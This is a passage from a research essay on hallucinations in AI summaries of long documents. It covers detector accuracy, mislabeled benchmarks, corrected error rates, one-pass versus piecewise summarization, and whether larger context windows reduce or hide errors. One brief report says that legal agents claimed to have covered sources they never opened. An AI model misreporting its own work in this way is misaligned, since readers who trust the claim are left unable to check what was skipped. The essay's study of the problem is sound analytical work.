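|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 score the same at 100,000 tokens but make different kinds of errors. DeepSeek-v3 passed 98% of the faithful summaries but caught only 36% of the faulty ones, down from 58% at 16,000 tokens, so a pass from it is weak evidence that a summary of a long text is sound. Claude caught 68% of the faulty summaries but also flagged 34% of the faithful ones, so any given flag may well be a false alarm.

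The two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, so their scores are imprecise. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 76% for Claude and from 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Claude's interval includes its score at 16,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-v4-flash's includes its lower starting score, so either change could be due to chance. The gap between the two models at 100,000 tokens is better supported.

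The summaries get longer along with the sources, which gives a detector more claims to check. The share of faulty summaries with planted errors also varies, from about 61% at 32,000 tokens to 40% at 100,000. If planted errors are easier to catch, the longest setting is harder for a reason unrelated to source length.

Errors that a model writes on request are probably easier to detect than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors by F1 score on several sets of answers written from supplied documents. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are wrong with the share of wrong items that get flagged, and its maximum is 1. A fine-tuned detector scored 0.996 on a dataset of wrong answers written on request, but 0.67 and 0.66 on two datasets of natural errors. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the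 gap is very large.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was trained on over 5,000 examples of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and still scored 76.0% at 100,000, which suggests that training on medium lengths carries over to longer ones. However, some of the gain may come from recognizing how the planted errors are written, because the training data included errors planted in the same way as those in the test. A version trained without those examples scored 57.7% at 16,000 tokens and 71.0% at 100,000.

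Other small models failed almost completely. Llama 3.1 8B got nothing right at 64,000 tokens or beyond, because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of checking the one it was given. MiniCheck, a model trained to check single claims, caught 2% of the faulty summaries at 16,000 tokens and none at 100,000.

At 100,000 tokens, Claude's score fell from 67% to 48% when the summary came before the novel in the prompt instead of after it. Asking the models to reason step by step before giving a verdict raised Claude's score to 75% but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 67% to 61%.

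Some errors are much harder to catch than others. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Even the strongest detector can miss an error when the summary takes a real detail from the source and attaches it to the wrong event. In one passage of a novel, an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion, while another 70,000 leave for a different war. DeepSeek-v4 gave full marks to a summary that said he sent 70,000 against the rebellion. That number appears in the novel, just as the broken scanner in the hospital example appears in one of the reports.

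Results on novels may not carry over to news or inspection reports. A novel has one continuous plot, and checking a summary of it often means inferring what happened from dialogue. But its chapters don't repeat or contradict one another the way five reports on the same subject might.

Chen and colleagues found a decline at much shorter lengths. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. All six detectors they compared by length did worse on texts over 5,000 characters (about 800 words) than on texts under 1,000 characters. The F1 score of a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.71 to 0.62, and the largest drop was from 0.74 to 0.51. F1 also depends on how common errors are, so part of the drop could come from a different share of wrong answers among the longer texts.

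### How mistakes add up

A detector that accepts a claim when any one document seems to support it becomes more likely to accept an invented claim as documents are added. If each document has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the detector accepts an invented claim 10% of the time with 10 documents and 63% of the time with 100. To keep the rate at 10% with 100 documents, the chance per document would have to fall to about 0.1%.

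A detector's mistakes across documents aren't independent, because it checks the same claim each time and some invented claims are more convincing than others. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found that models tend to accept a claim that is true but missing from the source, because it matches what they learned in training. Such a claim could fool the same detector in every document. The documents may also resemble each other, so a phrase the detector misreads in one inspection report may appear in the next four.

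If the detector wrongly accepts the same 1% of invented claims against every document and never accepts the rest, it accepts 1% of them however many documents it checks. If it wrongly accepts 1% against each document but never the same claim twice, the rate is 10% for 10 documents and 100% for 100. The figures for independent mistakes lie between these limits, and only a test with the real documents can show where a given detector falls.

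The results from Wan and colleagues are inconclusive. On DiverseSumm, which has 10 articles per set, GPT-4o reached 53.0% balanced accuracy with the highest-score rule and 57.4% when it read everything at once. MiniCheck scored 49.3% with the highest-score rule, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. False matches could explain these low scores, but so could correct claims that need evidence from more than one article. On MultiNews, which has three or four articles per set, the highest-score rule did better than full reading, at 60.0% against 52.2%.

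Dividing the summary into pieces has the opposite effect. *LongNovel* includes a method that splits each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, checks each against part of the novel, and rejects the whole summary if any piece fails. Before rejecting a piece, the method checks it again against the full passage. Even so, DeepSeek-v3 passed only 8% of the faithful summaries at 100,000 tokens, compared with 98% when it judged them whole. Small error rates are enough to cause this. If the detector has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each piece, a faithful summary of 60 pieces passes only 16% of the time. GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes on individual pieces and did about as well with this method as without it.

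### Marking the unsupported words

Detectors that mark the exact unsupported words are still weak. Huang and Lane tested seven detection methods on SHAM-Bench, which has 6,461 examples from six tasks. More than half of the examples are summaries. The highest average F1 score for marking the right words was 0.518, from a model trained on the RAGTruth dataset. GPT-5 mini, prompted without special training, scored 0.498, and 0.691 when it only had to pick out the sentences containing an error.

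RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the examples in SHAM-Bench, which favors detectors trained on RAGTruth. The table shows how well three detectors marked the unsupported words in summaries from three sources. FaithBench contains summaries by recent language models, and the Zhou dataset contains summaries by much older systems.

| Detector | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
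| LettuceDetect, also trained on RAGTruth | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5 mini with a prompt | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

The detector with the best score in the first column did worst on the Zhou summaries. All three detectors did poorly on FaithBench. The Zhou scores make any detector that flags too much look better than it is, because 91% of those summaries contain a hallucination.

These results also show little about long sources. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that the longest document in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens, so it tests a detector on longer text using a new set of 337 examples. These average about 17,500 tokens, and their errors were planted.

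GPT-5 mini's low score for marking words partly reflects disagreement over where an error begins and ends. It marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that annotators had labeled as unsupported. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 passages that GPT-5 mini missed entirely, and it classified 64% of them as labeling errors, such as text that the source does support. Leaving those out would raise the share GPT-5 mini found from 75% to 89%.

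That correction probably makes the detector look better than it is. GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the detector, and no human checked its decisions. It also reviewed only the passages the detector missed, so the review could show that some misses were labeling errors, but not that some answers were counted as correct because the labels were wrong.

### When the labels are wrong

Other studies with human reviewers also found many incorrect labels. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that an existing dataset had labeled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers accepted or rejected each suggestion. They found errors in 128 summaries. Under the old labels, a perfect detector would have been marked wrong for flagging these. It would have passed only 74% of the "consistent" summaries, so its balanced accuracy could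 not have exceeded 87%.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, compared human labels with the verdicts of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. People then reviewed 141 cases in which the label and the two verdicts did not all match. When the models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

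The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding. A persuasive explanation could have swayed them, so a fairer test would hide which verdict came from a model. The team also did not review cases where the label and both models agreed, although all three can be wrong together. The articles averaged only about 370 words, yet the two reviewers initially disagreed on 12% of the contested cases in one dataset and 17% in the other.

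Models also miss errors that people catch. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected labels for chatbot answers to medical questions, then had medical experts review 834 sections that showed some sign of a dispute or a missed error. In 70% of the comparisons between an original annotator and an expert, the expert found an error where the annotator had seen none. In 21% of the sections, GPT-5 missed an error that the expert found. When two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. These sections are harder than average, so the rates don't apply to chatbot answers in general.

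Some disagreements about whether a claim is grounded have no right answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrects wrong labels but moves ambiguous claims to a separate dataset. A generalization that gives no quantity, such as "Hospitals lack nurses", could count as ambiguous.

Software isn't a safe replacement for human annotators. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that automatic labels for answers to general questions agreed with a human annotator much less than two humans agreed with each other. Some of the automatic methods flagged too many correct answers because they checked whether an answer matched a reference text, when the benchmark was supposed to measure whether the answer was true.

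Labels are likely to be worse for long sources, because an annotator has more text in which to overlook something. In TRIVIA+, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, and when two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. TRIVIA+ suggests that the long texts may have made the task harder. It used up to six labels per sentence to compensate, which would be very expensive for sources of 100,000 tokens.

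### Correcting a measured rate

When a detector flags 37% of a model's summaries, the share with hallucinations could be far from 37%. Let r be the true share of faulty summaries, h the share of faulty summaries that the detector catches, and f the share of faithful ones that it wrongly flags. The measured share m is then

m = r × h + (1 − r) × f

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (m − f) / (h − f)

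Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend an equivalent formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula dates from 1978 and was first used for medical tests. They also show that the uncorrected figure is too high when faults are rare, because most flags are then false alarms, and too low when faults are common.

At 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 68% of the faulty summaries in the novel test and wrongly flagged 34% of the faithful ones. If it flagged 37.4% of a new batch, the estimated share of faulty summaries, corrected for these error rates, would be (37.4 − 34) / (68 − 34), or 10%. Out of 1,000 summaries, it would have flagged 68 faulty ones and 306 faithful ones. DeepSeek-v3 would flag 5.4% of the same batch, and its corrected estimate would also be 10%. The two detectors have the same balanced accuracy, but Claude would flag almost seven times as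 many summaries as DeepSeek.

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the estimates of h and f. If Claude's false alarm rate were 30% instead of 34%, the corrected rate would be 19% instead of 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference between h and f is small. If a detector does no better than guessing, the difference is zero and no correction is possible.

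The false alarm rate for Claude comes from 50 faithful summaries, which would leave a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 45% around the corrected figure of 10%. Narrowing that to 5 percentage points either way would take about 2,400 faithful summaries that people had checked against sources of 100,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, then labeling more of whichever group, faulty or faithful, adds more to the uncertainty. A better detector would also reduce the labeling needed.

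An uncorrected rate is especially misleading in comparisons between short and long input. Suppose that exactly 10% of summaries contain hallucinations at both 16,000 and 100,000 tokens. With the catch rates and false alarm rates from *LongNovel*, four detectors would report the following:

| Detector | Share flagged at 16,000 tokens | Share flagged at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 37% |
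| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 22% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 12% | 5% |

Given the same summaries, a researcher who used Claude or GPT-5.2 as the detector would conclude that longer input causes more hallucinations, while one who used DeepSeek-v3 would conclude that it reduces them by more than half. Comparisons between summarization models have a similar weakness, since *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that detectors' errors in estimating accuracy vary from system to system, even when each claim has only one source document.

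To avoid this, a study has to measure the detector's error rates separately at each length, using summaries that people have labeled. Few studies of longer input have done so. Belem and colleagues, for example, checked the types of error by hand only in summaries of two documents, although their main comparison covers summaries of up to ten.

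## Do larger context windows reduce the problem or hide it?

Larger context windows probably both reduce the problem and hide it. The best recent models invent less than earlier ones did at the same input length, but progress is uneven, and one leading model kept to its documents less well than its previous version did. Summaries produced by reading everything in one pass have not proved reliably more faithful than those produced by working through the documents in pieces. Larger windows also let people request summaries of far more text than they could read themselves, and people who haven't seen the source are much worse at noticing a false answer.

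### Two positions and their predictions

On one view, small context windows cause part of the problem. If the documents don't fit, software has to truncate some of them, pick out passages or summarize in stages, and any of these steps can remove the fact that would have kept a claim accurate. A model with all five hospital reports in its input can count the nurse shortages and match the broken scanner to the right hospital. If so, newer models' summaries should contain a larger share of supported claims at the same input length. A summary written in one long pass should also be more faithful than one built in pieces by the same model from the same documents.

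The opposing view is that the failures of small windows are at least visible. In the newsroom test described earlier, ChatGPT accepted only 100 of the 300 documents, so users knew its answers couldn't cover them all. With a larger window, they would get an answer about all 300 but couldn't tell how much of the text had influenced it. If this view is right, error messages and cut-off inputs will disappear but unsupported claims will remain, and people will catch a smaller share of them as the input grows.

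A model with access to a document doesn't necessarily use it. The hospital summary tool described earlier used only a small fraction of each patient's notes. *Parthenon Law* reports that legal agents drafting in a single pass claimed to have covered sources they never opened. Such a claim is itself ungrounded, and a reader who trusts it has no reason to check the unopened sources.

The two views can both be right, because ungrounded claims could become rarer and harder to find at the same time. Let p be the share of claims that are ungrounded and q the share of those that readers catch. The share that gets past them is

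p(1 − q)

Suppose that 5% of the claims in a summary of five reports are ungrounded and the reader catches 80% of them, so 1% of the claims are ungrounded and go unnoticed. If a newer model summarizes 300 reports with only 2% ungrounded claims, but the reader catches just 20% of those, the unnoticed share rises to 1.6% even though the model makes proportionally fewer errors. The model would have to lower its rate to 1.25% to bring the unnoticed share back to 1%. These figures are made up, but they show that error rates alone can't settle whether larger context windows reduce the problem or hide it.

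### One pass or several

Hierarchical merging, which means summarizing parts separately and then summarizing the summaries, keeps each input short but gives the model several chances to distort a claim. If each stage turns 2% of the supported claims it handles into unsupported ones, a claim stays supported through h stages with probability 0.98^h. Summarizing each document and then merging all the summaries at once takes two stages, so about 4% of the claims become unsupported. Merging 100 summaries in pairs takes seven rounds after the initial summaries, so h is 8 and about 15% become unsupported. A single pass over all the documents does better than the first method if its error rate is below 4%, and better than the second if it is below 15%. A merge can also drop unsupported claims, so the comparison needs experiments.

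Wan and colleagues tested both forms of merging with GPT-4o on sets of five or ten documents. They also tested incremental updating, in which the model summarizes the first document and then revises the summary after reading each of the others, and a method that summarizes the documents in every possible order and combines the results. All four methods produced less faithful summaries than a single plain pass on every dataset.

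Incremental updating also left some documents in three datasets without a matching sentence in the summaries, because the model either kept its existing summary or switched to the latest document. Prompting the model to focus on certain documents worked somewhat better, but not always as intended. On PubMed, telling it to focus on the first documents produced the most faithful sentences about the middle ones. The team did not tune these prompts carefully, so better ones might change the ranking.

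Yang and colleagues found the opposite in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for long summaries of single Wikipedia texts of 7,000 tokens and compared summarizing in one pass with four alternatives, one of which was to split the text into chunks, summarize each and merge the results. The table shows how well the source supported each fifth of the summary, from 0 to 1. The last column gives the gap between the final fifth and the average of the first four, in points out of 100.

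| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Splitting and merging | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Model trained on long outputs | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

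Merging nearly removed the drop at the end. It also raised the average over the whole summary from 0.72 to 0.77, but that gain is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, one-pass summaries by the same model at the same length average 0.68, with a drop of 7.5 points, so the two baseline averages differ by about as much as merging improved the average. Looking only at the last column can also mislead, because context-aware decoding, which adjusts the model's word choices to follow the document more closely, has the largest drop but the same average as merging.

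Several differences between the two studies could explain why merging hurt in one and helped in the other:

- **Length of the summary.** GPT-4o's summaries were mostly around 200 words long. Llama's could run to well over 1,000, which gave a single pass much more room to drift from the source. Merging means that the model first writes each part with the relevant chunk as its only source.
- **Number of sources.** The chunks of one article follow each other, so a merge can largely put their summaries in order. Five reports on one event overlap, and a merge has to decide which statements are about the same thing.
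- **Room for improvement.** GPT-4o's inputs averaged roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, a small part of its window, and its one-pass summaries already scored above 90 out of 100 on three datasets. Llama is a much weaker model.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The results suggest that merging is worth trying when a small model writes a long summary of one long text, but is a poor default when a strong model writes a short summary of a few documents.

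A third study also supports summarizing in pieces. In *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2026) summarized meeting transcripts averaging 10,400 words, with the longest at 23,900. Their simpler method summarizes overlapping 2,048-token segments, joins the results and edits out repetition. An LLM judge rated consistency with the transcript from 1 to 5. The simpler method raised the score from 4.22 to 4.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 4.31 to 4.66 for Gemma 3 12B. In a fuller version, the model writes five candidate summaries of each segment and searches for the best combination, which raised the scores to 4.43 and 4.68. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B also scored 4.43 in a single pass.

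The judge's ratings should be treated with caution, because the judge gave the human-written reference summaries only 3.00 for consistency. Those summaries average 65 words, so the judge may have been rewarding detail as well as accuracy. The test also favors the fuller version, because the search selects summaries by the model's own ratings on the same four qualities that the judge scores. The simpler version doesn't have that advantage, and for Gemma it achieved nearly all of the gain.

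Qwen2.5 7B also wrote shorter summaries in one pass, averaging 163 words compared with 487 for the fuller method. If the same share of claims were ungrounded in both, the longer summary would contain about three times as many ungrounded claims. But the one-pass summaries left out a great deal. For transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens, they were shorter than 1% of the original. The judge's relevance ratings for one-pass summaries fell as the transcripts grew, while those for the fuller method stayed stable. Ryu and colleagues do not report consistency by length, so we can't tell from their study whether the one-pass summaries became less faithful with longer transcripts or only less complete.

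### Reciting, marking and selective reading

Other methods help a model focus on the relevant parts of a long text. Their main results measure the accuracy of final answers, so they are only indirect evidence about ungrounded claims in summaries.

Du and colleagues had models first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from what they had recited, with the long text removed. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when the input included about 26,000 tokens of padding. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% with no padding, so shorter input can't fully explain the gain.

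The team tested GPT-4o on two sets of questions from RULER, a standard test with long inputs. In the harder set, reciting raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy still fell as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, from 74.0% to 65.4% with reciting and from 71.4% to 63.2% without it.

The method also depends on finding the right evidence. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for open-weight models, because those models often failed to find the evidence and then did worse with the recital than without it. Once the long text is gone, the model can't recover a passage it missed. For a summary of many documents, a complete recital could be nearly as long as the documents.

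*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original text available instead. The model marks relevant passages with their block numbers, writes a short summary of that evidence for the question, and then answers. Before training the model, the team tested how much such a summary helps. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-Flash on questions about documents of about 15,000 tokens.

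| What the model received | Tokens added to the document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | – | 72.6% |
| Document and its own very short summary | 140 | 69.3% |
| Document and its own medium summary | 600 | 77.8% |
| Document and its own longer summary | 1,040 | 85.9% |
| Document and a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 460 | 96.7% |
| Claude's summary only | – | 93.0% |

Adding the model's own longer summary raised accuracy by 13.3 points, even though it lengthened the input. Gathering the evidence in one place evidently helped more than the extra length hurt, although the model also had another chance to work on the question. The very short summary lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because it left out something the answer needed. Claude's summary may have contained the answer, since Claude knew the question when writing it.

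The team then trained models with a reward that combines the answer with the intermediate steps:

reward = structure × [λ × answer + (1 − λ) × 2ES / (E + S)]

E is the score for the marked passages and S is the score for the summary, each from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the final answer counts. The last fraction is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. With E = 0.9 and S = 0.1 it is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. The structure term lowers the reward if the model skips a step.

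This reward encourages traceable evidence but doesn't directly test whether that evidence supports the summary. E measures whether the marked passages exist and overlap with reference passages. S measures how many words the summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A summary that changed "three hospitals" to "four hospitals" would score only slightly lower. Removing the summary step lowered the average score of the team's 14-billion-parameter model by 8.5 points, so the step helps the model answer, but those scores measure only final answers.

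*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) challenges large windows most directly. The team stored long inputs as files and let a model open parts of them with ordinary command-line tools. When the text in its window passed a set limit, the model summarized its progress and continued from the summary. Across all settings on seven tests of long documents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher with this selective reading than with full input, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher. For three open-weight models, generating a token also cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

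The largest gains for Opus 4.5 may be inflated because some inputs were much longer than its 200,000-token window, so the model could not have processed all of their text at once. This is less of a problem for GPT 5.6 Sol, whose window holds about a million tokens.

None of the seven tests involves writing a summary. Most of the questions depended on only a small part of the input, and the models typically read about the same amount however long the document was. LOONG, a set of 1,600 questions, each about several financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, is closer to summarization because most of its documents matter to the answer. Even there, selective reading lowered scores by at most 0.4 points. But a correct answer can still contain ungrounded claims. On RULER, for example, the score is the share of required answers that the model gives, so a model could add an invented item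 without losing points.

Selective reading also puts summaries at a risk that these tests wouldn't reveal. A model that searches the five inspection reports for the word "nurse" might write that hospitals D and E have enough staff without opening their reports. Running summaries can lose information in a similar way. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a series of coin tosses and keeps notes of limited length. It must eventually forget some results unless it can look them up in a complete record.

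The legal agents in *Parthenon Law* had such access to the originals, but short summaries of each document did not help them. If the agents had mainly lacked an overview, summaries should have helped more as the sources grew longer, but the study found no such trend. The study measured accuracy and completeness more than faithfulness.

### Newer models on the same test

We can only show that newer models support more of their claims at the same length if the test stays the same while the models change. Google's FACTS Grounding comes close to meeting this condition. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based on it. The table shows results from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which also covers tests of web search and factual memory.

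| Model | Grounding in a document | Search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 64.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% |

GPT-5 scored far higher on grounding than OpenAI's two earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.2 points lower than its predecessor, and their 95% confidence intervals (about ±2 points each) don't overlap. Even the best of these models failed on about a quarter of the prompts.

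The fall is easy to miss because Gemini 3 Pro led the overall ranking, with an average of 68.8% against 62.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted that the error rate fell by 55% on search and 35% on memory, but the error rate on grounding rose by a fifth. A buyer who wanted a model to summarize supplied documents would have picked the weaker one if they had chosen by overall score.

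These scores are weak evidence about the effect of window size itself. A 32,000-token document fits easily into the window of every model in the table, so any change must come from how a model uses the text. The scores also average over shorter and longer documents and date from December 2025.

Other comparisons have similar gaps. Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles in its leaderboard of hallucinations in summaries with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It also changed the prompt slightly, so comparing a model's scores on the old and new versions can't show progress. SummHay would be a better test of long input because its 100 documents total about 117,000 tokens, but the summaries that Wan and colleagues scored on it came from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

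The strongest evidence of improvement on very long inputs comes from questions about facts missing from the documents. With the same test method and 200,000 tokens of input, the lowest fabrication rate among the models tested fell from about 10% in the March 2026 study to 0.3% in the June study, although the June study covered more models.

A large window doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Dilmegani's test on figures missing from an earnings call, Kimi K2.6, with a window of about 256,000 tokens, gave the right response 94.6% of the time, and MiniMax M2.7, with about 200,000, did so 94.5% of the time. Both did better than Claude Opus 4.8, which has a much larger window. The models differ in many other ways, but a buyer can't judge a model by the size of its window.

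People who think large windows hide the problem can reply that these tests measure the kind of error developers have found easiest to fix. Declining to give a figure for DocuSign's carbon emissions is a narrow task with one right response, while summarizing 300 documents requires hundreds of decisions about how strongly to word a claim and which sources it covers. Even GPT-5.4, which almost never invented anything, got more combined questions wrong as the input grew. This reply shows that the good results may not carry over to summaries, but not that summaries of long input are bad.

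### Who would notice an error?

At 250 words a minute, a person can read five hospital reports of 3,000 words each in an hour. A set of 100 SummHay documents would take about six hours. Belcak and colleagues estimate that the window of GPT 5.6 Sol holds about 790,000 words, compared with 566,000 in *War and Peace*. Reading a full window would take more than 50 hours, and few people who ask for a summary to save time will do it.

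Citations make claims faster to check because a reader can go straight to the relevant passage. But in tests of research agents, the linked page often didn't support the claim.

Checking a random sample of claims takes less work than checking every one, and an organization can use the sample to estimate how reliable its summaries are. If 2% of a model's claims are ungrounded, though, someone who checks 10 random claims will probably find none of them, and would need to check 149 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An official who reads one summary with 50 claims still has to check all 50 to be sure of finding any ungrounded ones.

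*Parthenon Law* estimates that a lawyer needs an average of 12.6 hours for one of its legal tasks and that the AI system needs about ten minutes, a speedup of roughly 70 times. Neither estimate includes time to review the AI's draft. If the review took six hours, the speedup would be about two. Review is necessary because the best version of the system met 90.2% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 150 of 1,251 tasks. Missing facts were the largest identified type of failure, so the lawyer would have to look for what the draft leaves out as well as check what it contains.

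Experiments suggest that an assistant's wrong answers mislead people much less when they know the source. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with help from an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers instructed the assistant to give plausible wrong answers, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points among people who had watched the relevant part of the video and by 29 to 32 points among those who hadn't. Their confidence in their answers stayed about the same.

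A reader with a summary of 300 documents is mostly in the same position as someone who hasn't watched the video. The size of the effect may differ for summaries, because the assistant was wrong on purpose, while a summary mixes a few errors with many correct claims. That mix could make the errors harder to spot, or it could make each one less harmful. People who watched the relevant part may also have been more careful in general.

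The evidence that a misleading summary distorts people's memory is weaker. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants either read a summary or talked with a chatbot, and each could be honest or misleading. People who read the misleading summary recalled slightly more false memories than the honest and control groups, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect. People who talked with it were also the least confident in what they remembered, whereas participants in the video study stayed as confident as before.

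People may not realize how much a summary affects them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 participants AI summaries of Amazon product reviews along with the reviews themselves. Both changed participants' opinions, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but they often underestimated the influence of the summaries. This suggests that people can't reliably correct for a summary they distrust, though it doesn't show that the summaries misled them, since an accurate summary should change a reader's mind too.

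Supporters of large windows have a good reply to the argument that errors become harder to notice. That argument assumes that people check short summaries carefully, and many probably don't. If readers catch nothing in either case, q is zero for both, and the model with fewer ungrounded claims is better. A smaller window would replace one long pass with a search or a chain of summaries, whose omissions are at least as hard to see, and people still wouldn't read all 300 documents.

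Software can also do part of the checking, and unlike the model, it doesn't have to read everything at once. Several detectors get worse on long sources, but most claims need only one short passage to confirm them. The framework in *Parthenon Law* requires agents to run tools that check citations, dates and numbers before they finish. With GPT-5.5, the complete framework cut failures due to weak source grounding from 0.8% of all requirements to 0.3%, and halved failures overall. The share of tasks that met every requirement rose from 4% to 11%, so a lawyer would still have to correct about nine drafts in ten.
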